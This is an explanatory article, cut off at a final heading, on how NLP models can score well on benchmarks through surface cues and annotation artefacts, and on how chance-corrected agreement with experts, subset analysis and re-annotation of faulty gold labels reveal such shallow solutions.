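# Superficial understanding in NLP models: what agreement with expert labels and error analysis reveal about shallow solutions

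## How a model can score well without solving the task as intended

In natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, researchers compare models mostly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with reference answers, which are the labels or judgements that count as correct. These answers are called the gold standard and ideally come from experts. To score a model, a researcher runs it on every item and counts how often its output matches the gold standard.

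People usually use a test score to judge an ability. If a model labels 90% of the items in a reading test correctly, inferring that it can read assumes that a model without that ability couldn't get so many answers right. Testing specialists would say this assumes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The assumption has failed often enough with language models that a high score now needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of an ability.

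### Natural language inference and its datasets

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) uses the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise of its standard example.

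- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." If the caption is true, this must be true as well.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the caption does not settle it.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The task appears to isolate understanding, because it mainly requires a model to handle quantities, tense, negation and coreference.

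Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford NLI corpus, SNLI, from such items. About 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, read captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs.

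*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset of examples written to fool a model. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and wrote hypotheses until the model got one wrong or the permitted tries ran out. An item could enter the test set only after other people confirmed its label. The process ran for three rounds, each against a stronger model. RoBERTa, one of the best language models of 2019, labelled 92.6% of SNLI correctly after training on SNLI and MNLI, but only 31.1% of ANLI, where guessing gives 33%. Some of that gap comes from how the test set was built, since it includes only items that a similar model had failed.

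*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English tasks, including MNLI, sentiment in film reviews, paraphrase and grammatical acceptability. A model's GLUE score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores, and a public leaderboard ranked the entries.

### A classifier with one rule

A classifier could answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "not", without comparing the two sentences. For an SNLI premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a crowd worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", which this classifier would label correctly. But it would also wrongly answer "contradiction" for "The dogs are not asleep", which follows from the caption about dogs in the field, and for "The dogs are not hungry", which that caption leaves open.

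*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives exact counts for a similar rule, which predicts contradiction when an item contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of 206,175 MNLI training items, 14,671 (7%) contain one of these words, and 11,158 of those (76%) are contradictions. A classifier that also answered "entailment" for all other items would reach 38% accuracy overall, against 33% for giving the same answer every time. This cue adds about five points, so a high score requires many such cues together.

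The strength of the cue also depends on what counts as negation. Williams and colleagues used a broader, parser-based tag that picked out 31% of their development items, and 48% of those items were contradictions. They found that their baseline models did slightly better on these items than on the rest, and suspected that the models were using negation as a predictor. Consistent with this, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that models with standard training tend to do worst on neutral items that contain negation words, where predicting contradiction from negation gives the wrong answer.

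A word like "never" can be a surface cue, which is a feature of the text that predicts the label without determining it. A model takes a shortcut when it answers from surface cues or guesses instead of using the ability being tested.

### Where the cues come from

Hypotheses in natural language inference datasets contain accidental cues to their labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces these cues to the habits of people who had to write many hypotheses quickly. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, or to say that somebody is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write an entailed hypothesis, the writer can make the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a neutral one, the writer can add a purpose the premise does not mention. The instructions probably encouraged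 some of this, since "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick" appear in the official example and recur as patterns in the data. Length is also a cue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and entailed ones short.

These patterns are annotation artefacts, surface cues that got into a dataset through the way people wrote or labelled its items. In SNLI they are strong enough that a simple text classifier labelled about 67% of the hypotheses correctly without seeing the premises. Artefacts can arise even when every item is correct. The bamboo-stick item is a valid contradiction, but the problem is how often "not" appears in items labelled "contradiction".

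A bigger dataset does not help, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, showed why with a small model of biased writing. Suppose a word tells us nothing about the label in the language at large, so that half the possible items containing it have label A and half have label B. A writer who thinks of a B item with this word discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. For every A item that survives, only 1 − *r* B items do, so among the items with the word the share of A is

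1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With no bias the share is 50%. If writers discard half of the B items it is 67%, and at *r* = 0.8 it is 83%. The number of items appears nowhere in the formula, so more data from the same writers leaves the skew where it was. More data does make the skew easier to detect. With *p̂* for the observed share, *p₀* for the share expected without bias and *n* for the number of occurrences, the test statistic is

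*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n*),

which grows with the square root of *n*. The MNLI negation words (*p̂* = 0.76, *p₀* = 1/3, *n* = 14,671) come out at a *z* of about 110. The strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues applied to SNLI, after allowing for its 28,000 different words, works out at about 5.

They make the strong assumption that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. They defend it with the word "amazing" in film reviews. A program built to sort real reviews should use the word, because it usually does signal praise. But the word interferes with a test of whether a machine understands how people express opinions, since any competent reader knows that "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on what the score is supposed to measure. That seems right, though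 the assumption has exceptions even in their own data. When they looked at which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, some word pairs almost determined the answer by themselves, as a fact of English grammar.

### Why ordinary training rewards shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training items. It does not distinguish superficial cues from the intended solution, so the model can learn any feature that lowers the error. The usual test does not reveal the difference either, because researchers typically split one collection at random into training and test items, and any skew introduced by the people who wrote the items appears in both sets.

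In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of a model that scores well without solving the task as intended. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned to use location where a person would have used shape, because nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location.

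Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reviewed studies in which models picked up simple features early in training, before they learned more demanding ones. Most of those models had under a billion parameters and were fine-tuned for one specific task. They are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the finding describes earlier models better than current ones.

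### Telling a shortcut from its neighbours

People often confuse four things that call for different responses. A shortcut works on any item that contains the cue it relies on, including new items. Memorisation works on items the model has already seen, and it inflates a score when test items have leaked into the training data (contamination). A plain error is a wrong answer that no cue prompted, of the kind able readers also make. Finally, a model may use a valid method that the test's designers did not expect. For example, a program that translated a pair of sentences into logical formulas and ran a theorem prover on them would not read as people do, but if the translations were faithful, its answers would remain correct under any rewording.

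One right or wrong answer seldom shows which of these is at work. New items can, as in this idealised comparison:

| | The original item | A new item written in the same way | An item where the cue points to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | right | right | wrong |
| Memorisation | right | no better than without it | no better than without it |
| Plain error | wrong | usually right | usually right |
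| Valid but unexpected method | right | right | right |

Real models mix these strategies, and memorisation can be partial. In WNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, some hypotheses happen to appear in both the training and development items with opposite labels. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model that memorises the training items will get the matching development items wrong.

The last row of the table is contentious. Geirhos and colleagues concede that what counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging, and a critic can always call an unfamiliar method a trick. The sensible test is whether the method still works when the items change in ways that should not matter.

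Under a working definition based on behaviour, a model's success on a task is superficial if it disappears when the surface cue is removed or reversed, or if the model succeeded without the step that the test is meant to examine. Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, surprisingly well for their eyesight, until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. Similarly, in 2019, Google's language model BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension. *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, published in The Gradient, recounts how its score fell to chance once researchers had made cues such as the word "not" uninformative.

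The second half of the definition covers cases with no identifiable cue, such as a lucky guess at the end of a broken calculation. Both halves allow for degrees. For example, removing a cue may lower a model's score by ten points or by fifty. The definition concerns success on a particular task, so it leaves open the philosophical question of whether a machine can understand anything.

### How GLUE raised the suspicion

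When GLUE came out in April 2018, its creators' best model averaged about 70 out of 100, and they judged that solving the benchmark was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June. BERT scored 80.5 in October, and Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, told Quanta Magazine that the field reacted with incredulity (*Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*). *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) then reported a human baseline of 87.1, measured with crowd workers who had practised on 20 examples per task. By early July 2019, about fifteen months after GLUE's launch, the top model had passed that baseline with a score of 88.4.

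The speed was suspicious, and so were the results on GLUE's diagnostic set, a group of NLI items in which experts had targeted particular features of language, such as double negation, and had taken care to limit surface cues. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor, reported that models scored 0.42 on this set, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.80. On some features the models were at or below chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 0.80 came from NLP researchers and the 87.1 from crowd workers. The diagnostic items were also hand-picked to be difficult, and GLUE's creators had warned against using them to measure overall ability. Even so, scoring below chance on "or" is hard to reconcile with reading English at a human level.

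Bowman told Quanta Magazine that no single trick would solve GLUE and that many shortcuts would help, but that BERT had still learned something substantial about language. It was not possible to tell from the scores alone how much of BERT's performance came from shortcuts and how much from knowledge of language.

Finding out whether a model solves a task as intended takes several checks, and their order matters. The natural first step is to measure how well the model agrees with experts, corrected for chance and compared with how well the experts agree with each other. The next is to check the labels and the human baseline, because a right answer can count as an error if the gold standard is faulty. If the agreement holds up, it may still rest on surface features, and reading the errors carefully can suggest which ones. Experiments then test whether the model relies on those features, by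 withholding information the task requires and by using items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If a model explains itself and shows its working, researchers can also compare what it can explain with what it can do, and have experts grade the reasoning behind its correct answers.

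## Measuring agreement with expert labels

The simplest way to compare a model with experts is to count how often they choose the same label. The resulting percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the labels would match by chance and how often the experts agree with each other.

### Collecting the labels

Researchers first write guidelines that define each label and explain how to handle borderline items, then choose raters qualified to apply them. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, adds that raters should come from a well-defined population and work independently, so that any agreement comes from the guidelines and not from discussing particular items. The sample they label should also resemble the rest of the data. If the raters disagree too often on a trial sample, the researchers revise the guidelines and test again.

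The expertise annotators need depends on the task. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) notes that labeling legal texts often requires specialists, while the combined labels of several non-experts can be reliable for sentiment. James also warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias.

Researchers should measure agreement between the experts before settling disputes, because the labels are no longer independent once the experts have discussed them. They can then settle the disputed items by discussion or by asking another expert, and use the resulting labels as the gold standard. They then give the model the same guidelines and items and treat it as one more rater, comparing its labels with each expert's original labels. A score against the settled labels alone is hard to interpret, because an individual expert would not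 match all of them either.

### Correcting for chance

Observed agreement, *pₒ*, is the share of items on which two raters choose the same label. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of dialogues in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

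Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. It equals the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over all labels. The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and κ is the proportion of it that the raters achieved. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below that.

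Suppose an expert marks 100 of 1,000 items as positive. One model always answers "negative". Another model marks 100 items as positive, but the expert marked only 50 of those. A second expert also marks 100 items, including 70 of the first expert's, so the two experts disagree on 60 items.

| Compared with the first expert | *pₒ* | *pₑ* | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always answers "negative" | 0.90 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0 |
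| Model with 50 hits and 50 false alarms | 0.90 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Second expert | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Both models are 90% accurate, although one of them never finds a positive item. They also look close to the second expert on accuracy, with a gap of only four percentage points, but their kappa scores differ from each other and from the expert's.

### Choosing a coefficient

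Several other coefficients use the same formula but estimate chance agreement differently. Artstein and Poesio compare some of them on 100 utterances. The two raters agreed that 20 were statements and 50 were requests, and they disagreed on the other 30. In total, one rater used "statement" 30 times and the other used it 40 times. The last column below gives each coefficient's value for these data.

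| Coefficient | Estimate of chance agreement | Typical use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | Each rater's own label frequencies | Two particular raters | 0.348 |
| Scott's π | Label frequencies pooled across both raters | Two raters who stand for a larger group | 0.341 |
| Fleiss' κ | Pooled, as in Scott's π | Three or more raters, with equally many labels per item | 0.341 |
| Krippendorff's α | Pooled, with a small-sample correction | Missing labels, or labels on a scale | 0.344 |
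| Gwet's AC1 | A term that shrinks as one label becomes more common | Very uneven labels | 0.450 |

With more than two raters, Fleiss' κ averages the observed agreement over all pairs of raters. Krippendorff's α is based on disagreement. It equals 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*, where *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance. α can therefore count a difference between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5, as weighted kappa does for two raters. James states that α equals Cohen's κ when two raters label every item, but the table shows a small gap because α pools the raters' labels.

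Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, pointed out that κ is affected by bias, a difference in how often the raters use each label. For example, if two raters agree on 60 of 100 items, κ is 0.13 when they answer "yes" 60 and 70 times, but 0.26 when they answer "yes" 60 and 30 times. The raters who differ more in how often they answer "yes" get the higher κ because their expected agreement is lower. This is one reason to prefer pooled coefficients when the question is whether any qualified rater could reproduce the labels. Since Cohen's and Fleiss' coefficients are both called kappa, a paper also needs to name the one it used.

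### When one label dominates

The two experts who differ on 60 of 1,000 items agree on 94% of them. If each expert uses the positive label as often as the other, κ is 0.88 when half of the labels are positive, 0.67 when 10% are, 0.22 when 4% are, and −0.03 when 3% are.

The denominator of κ, 1 − *pₑ*, shrinks as chance agreement rises, so each disagreement lowers κ more. One more disagreement among 1,000 items lowers κ by about 0.002 when the labels are balanced and by about 0.013 when 4% are positive. In a small sample with few positives, κ can therefore depend on a handful of items. If both raters give every item the same single label, the denominator is zero and κ is undefined.

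Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance agreement without dropping sharply when one label dominates. For two labels, its chance term is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of positive labels, so the term approaches zero as one label takes over. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, reports 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879 for quality checks in which most decisions were "acceptable". The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated model-written evidence and justifications, and the same ratings gave a mean α of 0.157 but a mean of 0.764 on AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales. The low α probably reflects closely bunched scores more than serious disagreement.

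AC1 is a poor choice, however, for detecting a model that has learned to give the most common answer. In the first worked example, AC1 is 0.93 for the second expert, 0.88 for the model with 50 hits and 0.89 for the model that always answers "negative". It therefore ranks the model that finds no positives above the one that finds half of them. *ragR* (2026), a software package for assessing question-answering systems, reports κ and AC1 together as complementary measures, which is sensible if the table of counts appears beside them.

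### Confidence intervals and verbal scales

A κ calculated from a sample of items is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws items from the sample at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and then recalculates κ. This is repeated thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset of sarcasm in Yoruba, reports bootstrap intervals for each pair of its three annotators and Fleiss' κ for all three.

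A rough 95% interval for kappa is κ ± 1.96 × √(*pₒ*(1 − *pₒ*)/*n*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *n* is the number of items. In the first worked example, the interval is 0.58 to 0.75 for the second expert and 0.34 to 0.55 for the model with 50 hits. With 100 items in the same proportions, the intervals would be 0.41 to 0.93 and 0.12 to 0.77, and the expert's higher kappa could be due to sampling error. When the model and the expert label the same items, bootstrapping the difference between their kappas is a better way to compare them.

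Papers often describe κ values in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". They chose the boundaries by judgement, and other scales have different ones. According to Artstein, computational linguists have tended to treat 0.8 as the threshold for reliable labels.

No fixed scale for interpreting κ can suit every task, because κ depends on more than the raters' skill. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time, and whose errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, reach a κ of 0.49 with two equally common labels and 0.69 with ten. The agreement between experts on the same items is a better standard for judging a model's κ than adjectives such as "moderate" or "substantial".

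### Why agreement must be reported by subset

Even a precise κ can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose that 1,000 items have balanced labels and that a surface cue matches the correct label on 800 of them. A model that follows only the cue agrees with the experts on 80% of the items. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. A model that reads the items properly but makes mistakes on 20% of them, spread evenly, also has a κ of 0.6.

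| Items | κ, model that follows the cue | κ, model with evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 800 where the cue matches the label | 1 | 0.6 |
| 200 cue-opposed items | −1 | 0.6 |

The first model mislabels all 200 cue-opposed items, where the cue points to the wrong label. Both models still have an overall κ of 0.6, and a larger sample would only estimate that value more precisely. Researchers therefore have to report agreement by subset to distinguish the two models.

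Overall agreement among human raters can also look respectable when they agree poorly on part of the data. Artstein describes four people who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Their overall α was 0.786. It was 0.794 on replies that addressed the question, but only 0.097 on evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent, but they could not reliably rank evasive replies against each other. Artstein compares this to guessing the weights of a mixed group of elephants and mice. Two people will agree almost perfectly even if they can't tell a heavy elephant from a light one.

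Kappa can be misleading within a subset. If the experts gave every item in it the same label, *pₒ* and *pₑ* are equal and κ is 0 for any model that makes at least one mistake, whether it gets 5% or 95% right. This is a risk with cue-opposed items. For the rule that "not" means contradiction, for example, a subset might contain only entailed hypotheses with "not" in them. Plain accuracy is the right measure for such single-label subsets.

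### People and models reading implicit information

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) reports informative agreement figures by question type. The study used 15 short texts from SocialIQA, a dataset about social situations, and 15 from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. Two models from 2024, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, extracted what each text said and what a reader could infer, as statements of the form subject, relationship, object. They then reviewed their inferences and discarded those that seemed unsupported. They also worked out the order of events.

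People then judged whether each of the same statements was factual, deducible or wrong, whether it described an event or a state, and which of two events came first. The analysis used answers from 205 university students for SocialIQA and 75 online workers for COPA, after excluding anyone who failed an attention check. The table gives the share of questions on which a model matched the human majority, with κ in brackets. The last column shows how strongly people agreed on the majority answer, with SocialIQA first and COPA second.

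| Question | Mistral, SocialIQA | GPT, SocialIQA | Mistral, COPA | GPT, COPA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, deducible or wrong | 66.2% (0.46) | 55.9% (0.25) | 74.9% (0.44) | 64.9% (0.43) | 83.2%, 79.9% |
| Event or state | 94.7% (0.89) | 86.3% (0.72) | 87.7% (0.73) | 90.9% (0.82) | 81.6%, 89.3% |
| Order of events | 60.0% (0.46) | 33.3% (0.15) | 45.5% (0.19) | 33.3% (0.19) | 68.5%, 77.0% |

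The models did well at distinguishing events from states, which depends mostly on the wording of the statement. They did worst on the order of events, which a reader often has to infer. On SocialIQA, the models labeled 33.3% of the pairs "no clear relation", compared with 6.7% for the human majority. On COPA, the figures were 34.8% and 0%.

In the first row, Mistral's raw agreement is higher on COPA than on SocialIQA, but its κ is slightly lower. Mistral and the people both labeled most COPA statements "deducible", so more of the agreement was expected by chance.

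De Santis and colleagues conclude that the models were stricter than people about inferences in social situations, and that the difference narrowed on COPA. The second conclusion needs qualifying. The counts behind their percentages show that Mistral called 30 of 203 COPA statements wrong and people called 22 wrong, but only six statements were on both lists. People considered the other 24 that Mistral rejected to be deducible. Disagreement about individual items can occur despite similar totals, just as poor agreement on a subset can occur despite a good overall κ.

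The results suggest that these models stayed close to the literal text and often did not draw inferences that people found natural. The results are weaker evidence that the models lack understanding. The prompts included examples of what to reject, so some of the strictness may come from the instructions. The samples were also small. Mistral's κ of 0.46 on SocialIQA comes from 71 statements, which gives a rough interval of 0.28 to 0.63, and statements from the same text are not independent. The judges were students and online workers, so the study measures agreement with ordinary readers, not experts. A κ of 0.46 counts as weak on the scale De Santis and colleagues use, but as moderate on Landis and Koch's.

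### Would another expert agree more?

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, even though agreement between experts is often called the human ceiling. Suppose two experts are each right on 90% of items with balanced yes-or-no labels, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, for a κ of 0.64. A model that was always right would agree with each of them 90% of the time, for a κ of 0.8. Agreement between experts is better understood as the level that one more expert would be expected to reach.

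*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned that idea into a statistical test for researchers who want to replace human raters with a model.

1. At least three people, ideally experts, label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one expert aside. For each item, they calculate the share of the remaining experts who chose the model's label, and the share who chose the label of the expert set aside.
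3. The model wins an item if its share is larger, and the expert wins if theirs is. The difference *d* is the proportion of items the expert wins minus the proportion the model wins.
4. A one-sided t-test checks whether *d* is below an allowance, ε, using *t* = (*d* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the item results.
5. The researcher repeats this for every expert and corrects the results for having run several tests.
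6. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the experts.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the test is most lenient where labels are most expensive. Suppose a model wins 8 of 100 items against an expert, loses 16 and ties on the rest. Then *d* = 0.08 and, with ε = 0.2, *t* is about −2.5, so the model succeeds despite losing twice as often as it wins. With ε = 0 it would fail. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. An allowance near zero is suited to testing whether a model agrees with experts as well as another expert would, and Calderon and colleagues use zero to test whether a model outperforms people.

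If there is only one expert, the test can be whether the model matches the expert more closely than non-experts do. This test is easier to pass, especially if the non-experts are weak.

Uneven labels are a more serious problem. The model that always answers "negative" would pass if experts marked 10% of items as positive. It can score worse than the held-out expert only on items that expert marked as positive, so *d* cannot exceed 0.10, well below the allowance of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues found this weakness in their own data, in a set of summary ratings where 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5. They propose giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

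*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that handles this better and does not need the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the model's label and compares Krippendorff's α before and after. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by less than a tenth. If three experts agreed as well as the pair in the first worked example, replacing one with the model that always answers "negative" would lower α from 0.67 to about 0.30, when the permitted drop is only 0.03.

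Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's label raised α above the human level, as expected from the arithmetic of the human ceiling. But no model passed on a dataset about loneliness where the human α was 0.90, so models did not fail only on tasks where people disagree.

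Testing subsets separately also changed the results on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the test pooled all the raters, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

Passing the test means that a model can stand in for another member of a particular pool of raters, so it is evidence of expert-level agreement only when the pool consists of experts. Passing does not rule out a shortcut, because if the experts' κ with each other were 0.6, a model that followed only a surface cue could pass by reaching 0.6 with each of them. The test also cannot detect errors that the model and the human raters share, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge.

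## Checking the gold standard and the human baseline

A disagreement between a model and the gold standard counts against the model only if the gold standard is right. The label may be wrong, or competent readers may disagree about the item, so that no single label is correct. The human baseline can also be unreliable, because the people who were tested may have had little training, time or pay.

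### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have the wrong label. A model that answers every item correctly scores 95%, because its answers differ from the labels on those 50. A second model reproduces all 50 wrong labels and gets 910 of the other 950 items right. It scores 96%, although only 91% of its answers are correct.

Let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *a* the model's accuracy on correctly labelled items and *m* the share of the wrong labels that it reproduces. Then

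measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*.

If a fraction *e* of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − *e*. A model that reproduces every wrong label and gets a fraction *a* of the other items right scores higher than the perfect model once its true accuracy, (1 − *e*)*a*, exceeds 1 − 2*e*. This threshold is 90% when 5% of the labels are wrong. A model is unlikely to match so many wrong labels by luck, but it could learn them if the test items had leaked into its training data, or if the training items contained the same systematic mistakes, which it would learn like any other cue.

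Wrong labels also account for a larger share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the model reproduces none of them, the wrong labels cause about a fifth of its apparent errors when it fails 20% of the correctly labelled items, and almost three quarters when it fails only 2%.

### What re-annotation found

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts reviewed 100 questions from each subject. They checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key gave that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the sampled questions, including 57% of those in virology. An estimated 6.49% of questions in the whole benchmark are faulty.

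Gema and colleagues argue that such errors change the ranking of models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first after they removed the faulty items. The models' scores were close, however. Only three percentage points had separated first place from 16th, and on the 43 remaining questions a single answer separated first place from fifth. The gain in accuracy, from 57% to 93%, is therefore better evidence of the damage. Faulty labels alone can't explain another of their results, GPT-4's fall from 91% to 43% in human sexuality. If its answers had stayed the same, at least 84% of the items would have to be faulty.

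In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on faulty items as on sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation, which would make these models resemble the second model in the calculation. The law results could also have an explanation other than memorisation. Many of the questions are based on US law without stating it, and a model that defaults to US law will give the expected answer even when the question is unclear.

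Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as solved. They had several models answer each question and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, then corrected wrong labels and dropped questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. Of 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, they dropped 26 and relabelled one.

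The effect of cleaning varied widely between benchmarks. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. It fell only from 16.6 to 15.0 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether models can identify what a pronoun refers to. In one item, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, all from January 2025 or earlier, answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

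Cleaning the benchmark also exposed a failure that the label errors had helped to hide. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so even after correctly working out the order. Neither the benchmark nor the models were therefore to blame for all the remaining errors.

### Answer keys that models have outgrown

On harder benchmarks, the experts who write the answers make mistakes too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks and sort the problems they found by cause. The model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

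| Benchmark | Faulty question or reference answer | Correct answer graded as wrong | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |

On the first four benchmarks, the physicists examined 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by the model. The model was at fault on only 12. Some of the grading errors were elementary. PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the same number written as √6*P*/18. Other questions left out information needed to solve them. The answer to one CritPt question was an energy that changes by a factor of four depending on a convention the question didn't specify.

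The clearest evidence of how correcting questions affects scores comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems. The physicists checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. The evidence from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is weaker. The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116 and the average number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91. The whole rise therefore came from dropping questions, and the model might have failed some of those even if they had been corrected.

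Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found errors in their own answer key. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, with answers that would be hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but when the specialists re-examined these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. It failed only a problem that asks for an equation to fit a curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem's solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

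Rechecking only the items on which a model was marked wrong saves expert time, but it mostly finds label errors that lowered the score. If the model and the gold standard share a mistake, nobody rechecks the item. Shared mistakes could occur even on unpublished problems, since some of the specialists behind *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools for their own solutions. Researchers should also have experts recheck a random sample of items on which the model and the gold standard agree, without knowing the agreed answer. Gema and colleagues sampled questions regardless of how models had answered them, so they could spot suspiciously good results on faulty items.

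### When competent readers disagree

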